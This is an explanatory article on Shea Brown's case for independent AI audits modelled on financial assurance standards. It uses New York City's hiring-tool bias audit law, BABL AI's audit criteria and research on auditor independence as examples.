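# Shea Brown's case for independent, criteria-based AI audits modeled on financial auditing

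## Shea Brown and how a financial audit works

Shea Brown, founder and chief executive of the audit firm BABL AI, argues that independent auditors should check claims about AI systems the way they already check company accounts. The auditor would gather evidence about a stated claim, compare it with agreed criteria and issue a formal opinion that others can rely on. Brown believes that the auditing profession settled most of the rules for such opinions long ago, and that the AI field should borrow them and put its own effort into the criteria.

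Brown came to auditing from astrophysics. He is a fellow at ForHumanity, which writes audit schemes for AI regulations, and its *Shea Brown* profile says he earned his doctorate at the University of Minnesota. He then spent 11 years on the faculty of the University of Iowa, according to the biography under his *Continuous AI Assurance Still Starts With a Point in Time* (2026). BABL AI, which sells the kind of audit he recommends, has audited AI systems since 2018, according to its *About Us* page.

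Brown (2026) starts from the problem that vendors call their systems "fair", "transparent" or "safe" and outsiders have no consistent way to check. In *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, he proposes assurance, meaning an independent professional's evidence-based opinion on a claim, given so that other people can rely on it. He distinguishes this from testing. Engineers can measure the rates at which a hiring algorithm selects women and men. Assurance usually goes further, with someone independent judging whether the measurements support the company's claim. Brown concedes that AI systems are more dynamic and complex than balance sheets, but he bases his analogy on the relationship between a claim, the evidence for it and an independent opinion, which he takes to be the same in AI and financial auditing.

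### The audit of a company's accounts

Investors in a large company own a business that other people run, so they depend largely on its managers to tell them how it is doing. Railroads were the first private enterprises to raise capital on a very large scale, and the resulting split between managers and investors gave rise to much of modern accounting. This history comes from *In the Arena*, a speech to accounting academics by a board member of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US regulator of auditors.

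A company's managers prepare its financial statements, a structured account of its resources, debts and results, and remain responsible for them throughout the audit. The International Federation of Accountants' *International Standard on Auditing 200*, which sets out the auditor's overall aims, defines the purpose of an audit as raising users' confidence in those statements.

Before the audit starts, management accepts responsibility for the financial statements and the internal controls behind them, and agrees to give the auditor full access to records and staff. The auditor then studies the business to find where the statements are most likely to be wrong, whether through error or fraud, and gathers evidence accordingly. Only material misstatements count against the company, meaning those that, alone or together with others, could reasonably be expected to influence the economic decisions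 of people using the accounts. In a multinational's accounts, a lost invoice for office chairs is very unlikely to be material, but a factory that does not exist certainly would be. Finally, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the statements follow the applicable reporting rules in all material respects.

The auditor's opinion provides what IFAC calls "reasonable assurance", a level of confidence that is high but not absolute. Auditors test samples, internal controls can fail, and most of the evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive, so there is always some risk of approving accounts that are materially wrong. Auditors divide this risk into the chance that an item contains an error, the chance that the company's own controls miss it, and the chance that the audit misses it. They can directly influence only the last of these, so they look harder where the other two are high.

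The opinion also gives no assurance that the company will survive or that its managers have run it well, though many readers of accounts might suppose it does. A company can go bankrupt a few months after a clean opinion even if the auditor made no mistake.

Brown accepts that an audit does not deliver certainty. He attributes its credibility to the auditor's accountability to ethical standards, independence requirements and a method that others can see and challenge. In finance, much of that accountability came only after the collapses of Enron and WorldCom, when the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and created the PCAOB to regulate the auditors of public companies from outside the profession. In 2024 its inspectors visited 171 firms and reviewed parts of 803 public-company audits. The PCAOB speaker believed that inspections had greatly improved audits, but acknowledged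 that there is still no universally accepted definition of audit quality. Because financial audits are supervised in this way, AI audits that borrow their method may not carry the same weight without similar supervision.

### Accounting rules and auditing rules

A financial auditor works with two rulebooks, and the bodies that write them have confusingly similar names.

Accounting criteria specify what a company should report and how. The best-known international set is the IFRS Accounting Standards. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) writes them, according to the IFRS Foundation's *About us* page, and the Foundation counts more than 140 jurisdictions that require companies to use them. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes auditing standards, which set out how the auditor should plan the work, gather evidence and report.

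Suppose a manufacturer ships goods in December and receives the money in February. The accounting criteria determine which year's revenue includes the sale, while the auditing standards cover how the auditor confirms that the sale took place.

Brown's argument depends on this distinction. He thinks the AI field already has a usable rulebook for auditors, and that its main gap is the lack of a counterpart to IFRS, a set of accepted criteria for technical claims about how a system behaves.

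### ISAE 3000

Brown has in mind the IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the international standard for assurance on matters other than historical financial information. Auditors can use it to check, for example, a sustainability report or a company's statement that it has complied with a law. They do not have to be accountants, but they must be bound by ethical and quality-control rules at least as demanding as those for accountants. BABL AI describes its audits as ISAE 3000 engagements.

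The IAASB analyses all such work in terms of something to measure, criteria for measuring it, and the resulting information. In a financial audit, these are the company's financial position and performance, the accounting rules, and the financial statements. For greenhouse gases, they are the emissions, a measurement protocol, and the published emissions statement. For a hiring algorithm, they might be the tool's decisions about applicants, a limit on how far selection rates may differ between groups, and the calculated rates.

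The standard has five roles. Suppose a software company sells a tool for screening job applicants and states that the tool's selection rates for men and women, and for each racial group, stay within a published tolerance. A large retailer wants an independent opinion on that statement before buying the tool.

| Role | What the party does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible party | Answers for the thing under examination | The software company |
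| Measurer or evaluator | Applies the criteria and produces the result | A data-science firm that calculates the selection rates |
| Engaging party | Commissions the auditor and agrees the terms | The retailer |
| Practitioner | Gathers evidence and gives the opinion | An independent audit firm |
| Intended users | Make decisions using the result | The retailer, and a regulator with an interest in the tool |

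Brown sketches much the same division of labour for AI, in which a client or regulator both commissions the work and relies on it. One organisation can hold several roles. The software company could calculate its own selection rates and hire the auditor, which would make it the responsible party, the measurer and the engaging party. The IAASB permits this and treats it as common, but it does not let the auditor be the responsible party, engaging party or intended user. The responsible party also cannot be the only intended user, because the audit is supposed to give confidence to somebody else.

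The type of engagement also depends on who does the measuring. If the data-science firm or the software company calculates the rates and the auditor gives an opinion on the result, it is an attestation engagement. An ordinary financial audit works the same way, because management prepares the accounts. If the auditor also calculates the rates, it is a direct engagement. The IAASB wrote the detailed requirements of ISAE 3000 for attestation engagements and lets auditors adapt them for direct ones. It does not let the software company turn a direct engagement into an attestation engagement by signing a statement afterwards that accepts responsibility for the auditor's figures.

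#### Suitable criteria

Before accepting the job, the auditor has to judge whether the criteria are suitable. The IAASB sets five tests, and each has a fairly concrete meaning for the hiring tool:

- Relevant criteria produce information that helps the intended users decide. The retailer wants to know about applicants like its own.
- Complete criteria leave out nothing that could reasonably be expected to affect those decisions. A limit that covered sex and ignored race would probably fail.
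- Reliable criteria let different auditors reach reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances, so they must specify whether "selected" means invited to an interview or hired.
- Neutral criteria produce information free from bias. A tolerance that the software company chose after seeing its own results would be suspect.
- Understandable criteria give results that the intended users can follow.

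Brown uses these tests mainly to force vendors to be specific. An auditor can give an opinion on a claim that selection rates are balanced within a defined tolerance, measured as a named standard prescribes, but not on the bare claim that a system is fair. The tests do not identify a single correct measure, however. In the IAASB's own example, one company might measure customer satisfaction by complaints resolved and another by repeat purchases, with different results. Somebody still has to choose the measure, and for a contested idea like fairness, that choice may matter more to applicants than anything the auditor does later.

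How closely the auditor must examine the criteria depends on where they came from. Established criteria come from law or regulation, or from recognised expert bodies that follow a transparent process. The auditor may presume that they are suitable if they meet the users' needs and nothing suggests otherwise. Specially developed criteria are written for a particular engagement, and the auditor may not presume that they are suitable. They are unsuitable if they would produce a misleading report, and the IAASB thinks it desirable for the intended users or the engaging party to acknowledge that the criteria fit the users' purposes. Brown considers most of today's AI criteria specially developed.

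If suitable criteria exist for only part of the subject, the auditor can audit just that part. The software company could get an opinion on its tool's selection rates even if nobody had agreed on how to judge whether the tool picks good employees. The report may then need to state that it does not cover the whole tool, because readers could easily mistake it for a general endorsement.

#### What the auditor concludes

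An auditor can offer reasonable or limited assurance, in either an attestation or a direct engagement, which makes four types of engagement in all. The level shows in the wording of the conclusion. For the hiring tool, a conclusion with reasonable assurance might read:

> In our opinion, the company's statement that its tool's selection rates are within the published tolerance is, in all material respects, fairly stated.

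With limited assurance it would be closer to this:

> On the work we have done, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the company's statement is materially wrong.

For reasonable assurance, the auditor gives an opinion that the statement is right. The auditor must examine the controls over how the figures were produced, and might recalculate the selection rates from the original application records. For limited assurance, the auditor searches less extensively and reports only having found no reason to think the statement wrong. It could be enough to question the data-science firm about its method and look for odd jumps in the monthly figures. The auditor must tell readers in the report that limited assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance.

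Limited assurance is cheaper than reasonable assurance, but criteria unsuitable for one are also unsuitable for the other, and the threshold for a material misstatement is the same. Under the IAASB's rules, an auditor who fails to find enough evidence for reasonable assurance may not switch to limited assurance for that reason.

At either level, an auditor who examines a process over a given period draws a conclusion about that period and says nothing about whether the process will keep working afterwards. Brown similarly describes the independent professional's task as making a judgment, on a particular day, about past evidence.

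The auditor can also decline to give a clean conclusion. If the selection rates were sound apart from one region where records were missing, the auditor could give a qualified conclusion, approving the statement "except for" that region. If the published rates were wrong throughout, the conclusion would be adverse. If so many records were missing that the auditor could not form a view, the auditor would disclaim a conclusion or, where the law allows, withdraw from the job.

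## What Brown means by a criteria-based audit

Brown's analogy depends on the relation between claim, evidence and opinion, so software doesn't have to resemble a balance sheet. Auditors have long worked on subjects other than financial accounts. Brown mentions environmental auditing, cybersecurity and sustainability reporting, all of which needed new methods to develop. Suppose a company makes a claim, whether about revenue or job applicants, that is specific enough to be wrong, and evidence exists that could disprove it. If someone with no stake in the answer weighs that evidence and is accountable for the conclusion, outsiders gain a reason to believe the claim.

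Brown's argument requires a more definite claim than "the system is fair." Two competent auditors could study the same hiring tool, agree on every figure and still disagree about whether it is fair. One might approve because the tool selects men and women at equal rates, while the other might object that it rejects good applicants of both sexes. If they instead audited Brown's alternative, a claim about selection rates within a set tolerance, they should reach the same answer unless one made a mistake. However, this claim covers much less than fairness does, and a tool that picked applicants by lottery would probably satisfy it.

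### The criterion audit

Brown and five colleagues at BABL AI turned the argument into a procedure in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024). The paper defines a criterion audit as an independent external evaluation that uses criteria to determine whether an algorithmic system meets the requirements of a "normative framework", such as a law or a standard. The criteria are conditions that an auditor can observe or verify. The system must satisfy all of them, and each must be clear enough for the auditor to form an unambiguous opinion on it.

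The definition has four conditions. The criteria must be standardised and public, so that readers can see what the auditor checked. The audit must measure the system against a law or standard, which keeps the scope narrow and audits comparable. Auditors must have standardised training and accreditation, and follow professional standards of ethics and quality. The auditor must publish the results, at least in part, with some allowance for the company's security and intellectual property. The requirement for accredited auditors was still largely an aspiration in 2024, when the authors found that most AI auditors were learning on the job.

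These conditions exclude much of what people call an AI audit. Journalists who test a company's product from outside lack the access that a criterion audit requires. Risk assessments don't qualify either, because they produce an open-ended list of risks, and Lam and colleagues want an audit to produce a determination that readers can act on.

The audit has five steps:

1. Scoping: the auditor learns how the system works and what the company has already done about the law's concerns, usually through a questionnaire or interviews.
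2. Documentation: the company submits evidence for each criterion. The auditor reviews it, asks for more where necessary and forms an initial opinion.
3. Verification: the auditor checks that the evidence is genuine, perhaps by examining official communication logs or watching staff repeat a calculation, and then reaches a final opinion.
4. Public report: the auditor publishes the result for each criterion, the overall outcome and a formal opinion. The company may read the report beforehand, but only to point out factual errors and important omissions.
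5. Certification: the system receives a certificate stating whether it passed or failed.

In this version the company tests its own system and the auditor checks the work, which the authors call indirect verification. The alternative is direct assessment, where the auditor runs the tests. The two correspond loosely to attestation and direct engagements.

Direct assessment protects better against rubber-stamping because the auditor does not depend on tests the company designed. However, the auditor needs access to the system and must judge the rigour of their own tests. Indirect verification separates testing from judging and is more efficient for companies that already have internal audit teams, but the auditor sees mainly what the company has chosen to measure and submit.

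Lam and colleagues favour indirect verification, partly because they think an auditor who did the testing may lack critical distance. This argument is reasonable, but the firm also has commercial reasons for its choice. In *BABL AI*, a case study on the UK government's website, the firm says that the approach saves time and money. It also says that the approach reduces the auditor's liability, which does not help the people who rely on the report.

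### Fourteen criteria for New York

The paper's worked example is New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes the city as the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. The law covers automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a page from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

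The audit must examine disparate impact, which occurs when a tool's results disadvantage one group relative to another, whether or not anyone intended it. The main measure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. Auditors must report it by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

BABL AI's auditors check 14 criteria, here in simplified wording:

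| Section | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Disparate impact | 1. Define the tool under analysis |
| | 2. Define and describe the dataset |
| | 3. State which demographic categories the data can cover |
| | 4. Define positive and negative outcomes, if the tool selects people |
| | 5. Define the selection rate or scoring rate |
| | 6. Identify the favoured and disfavoured groups |
| | 7. Disclose impact ratios for all disfavoured groups |
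| | 8. Test the statistical significance of differences in selection rates |
| Governance | 9. Make a person or committee accountable for disparate-impact risks |
| | 10. Define that party's duties clearly |
| | 11. Show that the party has carried them out |
| Risk assessment | 12. Complete a risk assessment of the tool |
| | 13. Identify the relevant risks of bias |
| | 14. Evaluate those risks appropriately |

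The last six go beyond the law, which explicitly requires only the disparate impact analysis. Some details of the first eight also go beyond it, such as the significance test, which comes from federal guidelines on employee selection.

Lam and colleagues added the governance criteria because, in their experience, companies rarely reduce bias effectively unless somebody has that job. The accountable party must also have enough influence to change the product. They added the risk assessment because a company that has not thought about where bias might arise is likely to measure the wrong thing. Their example is a tool that shows recruiters candidates in pages, so that those on the first page are much more likely to get an interview. An auditor who finds this in the risk assessment should tell the colleague checking the impact ratios, who can then ask whether the company's measure accounts for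 it.

These additions make the audit more informative than the law requires, but an employer that wants only the legal minimum can look for a less demanding auditor.

### An invented calculation

The following figures are invented. A hiring tool assesses 200 applicants from group A and 200 from group B, and "selected" means invited to an interview.

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
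| Group A | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| Group B | 200 | 56 | 28% |

Group B's impact ratio is 28 ÷ 40 = 0.70. That is below the 0.8 threshold of the "four-fifths rule," which US employers and regulators use to spot possible discrimination. Wright and colleagues stress that this is a rule of thumb. A ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate further, but it does not settle whether the employer has broken the law.

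The significance test measures how easily chance could explain the gap. Across both groups, the tool selected 136 of 400 applicants, or 34%. If the tool treated the groups alike, the standard error of the difference between their rates would be √(0.34 × 0.66 × (1/200 + 1/200)), or about 0.047. The actual difference is 0.12, roughly 2.5 standard errors, and a gap at least that large would appear by chance only about 1% of the time.

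The auditor can check this arithmetic in minutes, but still has to make several judgments. The impact ratio is an estimate, and with samples this small its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.53 to 0.93. The data therefore give good evidence that the tool selects the groups at different rates, but weaker evidence that the true ratio is below 0.8. BABL AI's criteria require the company to report this uncertainty.

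The auditor must also decide whether an interview was the right outcome to count. Suppose the employer then hired 20 people from group A and 18 from group B. The hiring rates are 10% and 9%, so the same tool and applicants now produce an impact ratio of 0.90, comfortably above the threshold. If the tool only decides who gets an interview, the interview rate is probably the better measure, because hiring also depends on the interviewers' decisions. The company has to justify its choice of outcome and any cut-off score or default setting that affects who counts as selected, and the auditor decides whether the justification is good enough.

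A ratio of 0.70 would not make the tool fail. The 14 criteria require the company to disclose the ratio and explain why the group is at a disadvantage, but they set no minimum ratio. Brown's model claim about selection rates includes a defined tolerance, but BABL AI's criteria for New York have none. A job applicant who reads that a tool "passed" could easily think it selects all groups at similar rates, when the auditor has found only that the company analysed and managed the matter properly.

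Financial auditors avoid some of this confusion because they have four types of opinion with settled meanings. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that AI auditing has no widely adopted equivalent, and that readers may struggle to interpret even a simple pass or fail. The EU's rules for auditing large online platforms under the Digital Services Act specify three outcomes: "positive", "positive with comments" and "negative". New York's law specifies none, and an employer can meet the audit requirement by having the tool audited and posting a summary, however bad the results.

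### What the city's audits achieved

The first large check took place in October and November 2023, a few months after the law came into force. Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search for audits as job seekers would, spending up to half an hour on each employer. Most of the 391 employers sampled had hired Cornell graduates, so the sample may not represent the wider job market. The researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of these, 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York.

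The data cannot show whether the roughly 95% of employers without a posted audit broke the law. They may not use an automated tool, or may have decided that their tool falls outside the law. The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers could therefore use the same software, yet only one might need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance" because nobody outside the company can tell whether it has complied.

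The published results looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Yet auditors in a companion study said that many tools on the market, possibly most, fall below that level, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it. These employers may have had a sensible legal reason, since a poor ratio could help someone sue for discrimination, which might cost far more than the city's fine of up to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues cannot prove that employers held back bad results, but their findings are what one would expect if employers had.

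Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, later collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a larger set of 116 audits in 44 reports. Of these audits, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier figure, since an audit contains many ratios and is counted if any one of them is below 0.8.

Gerchick and colleagues were more worried about the quality of the data. In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants. Suppose the invented example had 40 more applicants whose group was not recorded, and all of them belonged to group B. If the tool rejected them all, group B's selection rate would fall to 56 out of 240 and its impact ratio to 0.58. If the tool selected them all, the rate would be 96 out of 240 and the ratio exactly 1. Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the published audits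 and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They recognise that the missing applicants are unlikely all to come from one group. When they assumed the same mix as among the known applicants, the share fell to 28%.

Auditors also disagreed about how to calculate the ratio. The city defines it relative to the most selected group, so it should never exceed 1, but 54% of the audits contained at least one ratio that did, usually because the auditors had chosen a different comparison group. This is a bad sign for Brown's approach, which depends on different auditors applying criteria consistently, because the impact ratio is about as simple as a technical criterion gets. An employer could also rely on an audit that pooled other companies' data and included little or none of its own, so even an accurate audit might reveal almost nothing about that employer's hiring.

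The city did little to correct any of this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The law firm DLA Piper summarizes the main figures in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same set. DCWP relied on complaints to find offenders, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached DCWP. It also had trouble identifying violations when employers disclosed nothing, according to a Comptroller's newsletter reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025). DCWP has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints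 and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

Most of this evidence counts against the law more than against Brown's model. New York adopted the model's independent auditor and published summary but left out much of the rest. It did not require accredited auditors or set a pass mark, and it let employers decide whether they were covered. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, add that the city's rules left auditors to work out what access they needed, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Brown and his co-authors had complained that the law did not require employers to act on any bias an audit revealed. But they also wrote that their method needs regulators, standard-setters and training bodies around it. New York shows how little an audit requirement may achieve without them, but it is no evidence that the full model would work.

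Some of the criticism applies to BABL AI's own audits, where the firm was free to require more than the law did. Gerchick and colleagues object to an auditor that declared that tools had "passed" even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. They do not name the auditor in the text, but the reports they cite are BABL AI's. They found no published audit in which the firm had failed a tool. That is weak evidence of leniency, because a company that fails has little reason to publish the result. The objection about missing data is stronger, because BABL AI's criteria require a company to disclose how many applicants are of unknown race or sex but set no limit on that number. A tool can therefore pass even when the race or sex of the vast majority of applicants is unknown.

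## Who may give the opinion: self-assessment, consulting and independent auditors

If a software company assessed its own hiring tool against BABL AI's 14 criteria and announced that it passed, Brown would not count the result as assurance, even if the work was honest and careful. The company profits if buyers believe the result, so buyers have good reason to discount it. Brown (2026) adds in *How Do You Actually Conduct a Bias Audit?* that regulators, corporate buyers and courts treat a company's own test results differently from results that a third party has verified.

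The objection to self-assessment applies even when companies are honest. Suppose half of all hiring tools meet the criteria, and an evaluator with no stake in the result passes 90% of the good tools and 10% of the bad ones. A buyer who sees a pass can then be 90% confident that the tool is good. Now suppose companies judge their own tools and give themselves the benefit of the doubt, passing every good tool and 60% of the bad ones. A pass then raises the buyer's confidence from 50% to only about 63%. These figures are invented, and a real buyer also wouldn't know how generous the company had been.

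Hiring an outsider doesn't necessarily make an assessment independent. Lam and colleagues define self-assessment as evaluation by the organisation itself, or by contractors without strong safeguards against conflicts of interest. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), which compares audit systems in fields from finance to food safety, describes two such cases among makers of hiring software. Pymetrics let its outside auditors conduct a "cooperative audit", in which the company helped frame the questions. HireVue hired the consultancy ORCAA, which reviewed the documentation for only one of HireVue's candidate assessments and did not independently evaluate the company's data or models. HireVue also made people sign a nondisclosure agreement before they could read the results.

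Self-assessment is much better than an outside audit at improving a system. A company's staff can examine the training data and change the design before the tool has rejected anybody, whereas an outside auditor usually arrives after the important decisions have been made. Internal evaluators benefit from access to relevant material and tend to improve how a company manages its systems, according to NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), part of a US Commerce Department report on AI accountability. Their work is also often the starting point for an independent evaluation.

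In comments collected in NTIA's *Required Evaluations*, the Business Roundtable asked the government to let industry assess itself, and the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents health insurers, called third-party audits "immature" as a way to detect or reduce bias. The missing data and inconsistent ratios in New York's audits support the insurers' point. But the weakness of outside audits is a reason to improve them, and it doesn't make a company's assessment of itself more credible. Brown notes that, as of April 2026, the EU's AI Act nonetheless allowed companies to do the required conformity assessment of hiring tools internally.

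Brown's own method also relies on self-assessment, because under indirect verification the evidence is the company's own tests. BABL AI admits in *Conducting third-party audits for automated employment decision tools* that a company can lie or alter its results in ways its auditors can't detect. The audit still adds something, because a sceptical outsider has looked for faults. Brown now describes direct engagements, in which the auditor does the measuring, as more thorough and as what organisations generally need when the audience is a regulator or a large corporate buyer. That is somewhat at odds with the 2024 paper's preference for indirect verification, but it is probably better advice for anyone worried about the company's stake in the result. Even then, the auditor may depend on the company for the applicant data.

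### Two routes to independence

Lam and colleagues accept an auditor as independent if it has no contract with the audited party, as with a government inspector, or if the audited party pays for the audit but rigorous safeguards protect the auditor's judgment. Ordinary financial auditors and BABL AI both rely on such safeguards.

The paper lists several possible safeguards: a ban on selling other services to audit clients, legal liability for auditors who give false assurance, standard criteria, a trained profession, and government selection of auditors. It also mentions intermediary bodies that would ensure regulators receive accurate data from large online platforms. A firm can ban cross-selling and publish its criteria on its own, but most of the other safeguards need a legislature, a regulator or an organised profession.

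In 2026 Brown defined an independent auditor more simply, as one with no financial or organisational relationship to the AI system. Read strictly, this definition would be hard to reconcile with taking a fee from the company that sells the system. The 2024 definition is more useful because it covers both the fee and what limits its influence.

Financial auditors have detailed rules on such ties. Under PCAOB's *ET Section 100*, for example, auditors lose their independence if they hold any direct financial interest in the client, or a material indirect one. New York's hiring law has a shorter list, excluding anyone who helped develop the tool, worked for the employer or vendor, or has a financial interest in either. But the law sets no requirements for expertise, as JD Supra's *NYC Local Law 144* points out, so in theory anyone without these ties can claim to be an independent auditor, even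 if they know nothing about statistics.

### Consulting, risk assessment and audit

Firms in this market sell at least three services that clients can easily confuse. They differ most clearly in what the client gets at the end:

| Service | What it produces | A finding about the hiring tool might be |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting | Advice on improving the system or the company's controls | "Lower the default cut-off score, which screens out many qualified women." |
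| Risk assessment | An open-ended list of risks, usually in order of priority | "Recruiters may never look at candidates beyond the first page." |
| Audit | A determination of whether the system meets the criteria | "The company has disclosed impact ratios for every disfavoured group, so it meets criterion 7." |

A report's name does not reliably show whether it is an audit. In 2021 Brown, Jovana Davidovic and Ali Hasan published *The Algorithm Audit*. Three years later Lam and colleagues, including Brown and Davidovic, listed it among qualitative assessments of risks or impacts, because by their later definition it was closer to an assessment than an audit.

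The difference matters most when one firm offers all three services to the same client. BABL AI's criteria for New York require the company to have a sound risk assessment of its tool. If consultants from the audit firm wrote that assessment, the auditors would be evaluating their colleagues' work. Even if the consultants had worked on something unrelated, the auditors would know that their firm might lose the consulting contract if they failed the tool.

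Enron is the standard warning against auditors consulting for the companies they audit. The energy company paid Arthur Andersen for both services. According to Raji and colleagues, many people believe that the consulting fees, and the fear of losing such a lucrative client, contributed to accounting that overstated Enron's profits by $1.5 billion. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act then barred auditors from selling many other services to the public companies they audit, including bookkeeping and outsourced internal audit.

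Ryan Carrier, ForHumanity's executive director, wants the same separation for AI. In Pondering AI's *Auditing AI with Ryan Carrier*, he says a firm may advise one client and audit another but may not do both for the same client. He does not object to the client paying for the audit.

A rule of this kind still allows an audit firm to have a large consulting business. Gies College of Business (2022) reported that the four biggest accounting firms got more than half their revenue from consulting. An audit client could therefore become a consulting client later, and that prospect alone may affect the auditor. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which financial auditors did lower-quality work for clients that had shown interest in buying other services later. In another study, car-emissions stations with more to sell their customers were more likely to pass cars that should have failed. A third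 study, however, found that opportunities to cross-sell had no effect on the quality of independent expert reports for takeover targets. On balance, the evidence supports a ban and suggests that it should continue for some time after the audit.

### Shopping for a lenient auditor

Even an audit firm that sold nothing else would have to worry about losing clients to less demanding competitors. Lam and colleagues admit that almost nothing stops AI auditors from making their audits as easy to pass as possible. Companies can look for the auditor most likely to approve them, which financial writers call opinion shopping. A firm that imposes strict independence rules on itself therefore risks losing business, and in New York auditors have an incentive to do no more than the law requires. Lam and colleagues warn that this can lead to "audit-washing", in which an audit distracts from or even excuses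 the harm it was supposed to prevent.

This admission comes from people who sell audits, and it weakens the case for relying on a firm's own safeguards. They contrast AI with finance, where they say strong independence rules have two hundred years of history behind them. That gives the auditing profession too much credit, because it had no outside regulator until after Enron.

Evidence from other industries suggests that the problem lies in who chooses and pays the auditor. Raji and colleagues report that car owners who can choose their inspector tend to choose a lenient one, and are less likely to return to an emissions station that failed their car. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors were more accurate when their fees came from a common fund distributed by the government than when the audited firm paid them. The trial is probably the best evidence, because random assignment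 makes it unlikely that differences between the firms explain the result. It did not involve AI, but an auditor of hiring software has a similar reason to please the client.

Familiarity with a client also seems to affect auditors' judgment. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were more lenient with businesses they had inspected before. Changing auditors regularly might help, but the evidence is mixed, and a new auditor needs time to learn how a complicated client works. One study of partner rotation in financial audits found few benefits, although companies corrected more of their past accounts in the first two years after a change.

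Raji and colleagues conclude that audited companies should ideally neither choose nor directly pay their auditors. Brown's model permits both if the safeguards are strong enough. A defender of Brown could reply that investors find financial audits useful even though companies pay for their own, and that no public fund exists to pay for thousands of AI audits. These are good practical reasons to allow client-paid audits for now, but they don't show that the safeguards work, especially when any client who dislikes them can hire another auditor.

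### An oversight board

Raji and colleagues propose a board modelled on the PCAOB, either inside a public agency or as a separate public-interest body. It would set the expected scope and standards of audits and monitor the auditors. It could also require companies to change auditors periodically, ban auditors from selling other services to audit clients, and punish auditors who broke the rules. They see significant benefits in having a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or a central fund pay the fees.

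They also want auditors to earn accreditation. Every scheme they surveyed in which the audited party chose and paid the auditor required it. They prefer accreditation by a professional organisation to a government licence, because licensing tends to reduce the number of people offering the service and studies disagree on whether it improves quality.

The authors consider lack of access the most significant weakness in AI auditing. Under their proposal, the board could vet auditors, and companies could then give those auditors controlled access without handing over the model itself. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) already tests facial recognition in roughly this way, by having companies run their models through a dedicated interface.

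Finally, every audit would end in a report, and a public database would hold at least a summary, though some summaries might be available only on request. This would make opinion shopping harder, because a company that had failed one audit could not buy another and publish only the second. It would also help show how many employers had paid for an audit and then kept it private, a question New York left open.

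Brown could accept most of this, since the 2024 paper also calls for regulators who can appoint independent parties and certify standards. But he says he gets nervous when people try to redefine how auditors' independence should work. A board could satisfy him on nearly everything by adopting ISAE 3000. The largest disagreement would remain, though, because ISAE 3000 allows the company under examination to hire the auditor.

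### Critics without access

Some of the best-known findings about AI systems came from people whom no company had hired. Raji and colleagues note that NIST's regular facial recognition tests did not measure differences between demographic groups until 2019, even though NIST had access to the companies' models. NIST had not looked for these differences because nobody had told it to. It began after *Gender Shades*, a study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, exposed them in commercial products. NIST's results showed that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

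Outside critics can choose questions that a company would rather avoid, and they don't need its permission to publish. But companies can obstruct them. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers studying its advertising, and Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action. Critics also see only part of a system, so their failure to find a fault is weak evidence that it has none.

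Raji and colleagues note that this work isn't conventionally called auditing, but the label matters less than whether the law protects the people doing it. A criterion audit checks only its criteria, so someone has to notice when they leave out something important.

### BABL AI's own position

BABL AI audits and certifies AI systems, consults on responsible AI and sells online courses, according to its own announcement, *BABL AI CEO Shea Brown Appointed to ForHumanity Board of Directors* (Werner, 2024). It also offers a certification for AI auditors. Laws requiring the audits Brown recommends would therefore create customers for several of its products. Lam and colleagues disclose that they all work for the firm and that widespread auditing is in its business interest.

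Brown comes closest to a rule about consulting clients when he warns that regulators will doubt an audit if the auditor's firm also advises the vendor, but he doesn't promise to refuse such audits. BABL AI has also said that its auditors follow ForHumanity's Code of Ethics, and the separation Carrier describes would rule out auditing a consulting client. The firm's audit reports, such as the *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025) for the hiring-software company Harver, have a section on independence, where a buyer should look for any such ties.

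Some of the help BABL AI gives before an audit comes close to consulting. If a prospective client isn't ready, the firm gives it guidance and begins the audit once it qualifies. According to BABL AI's undated services page, *AI Audits*, this preparation includes explaining how to test selection rates and impact ratios. Any auditor has to explain what evidence is necessary, but one who teaches a client how to do a test may later find it harder to criticise the test. On the same page, the firm offers to prepare companies for the EU's AI Act as their "dedicated internal audit partner", with an action plan.

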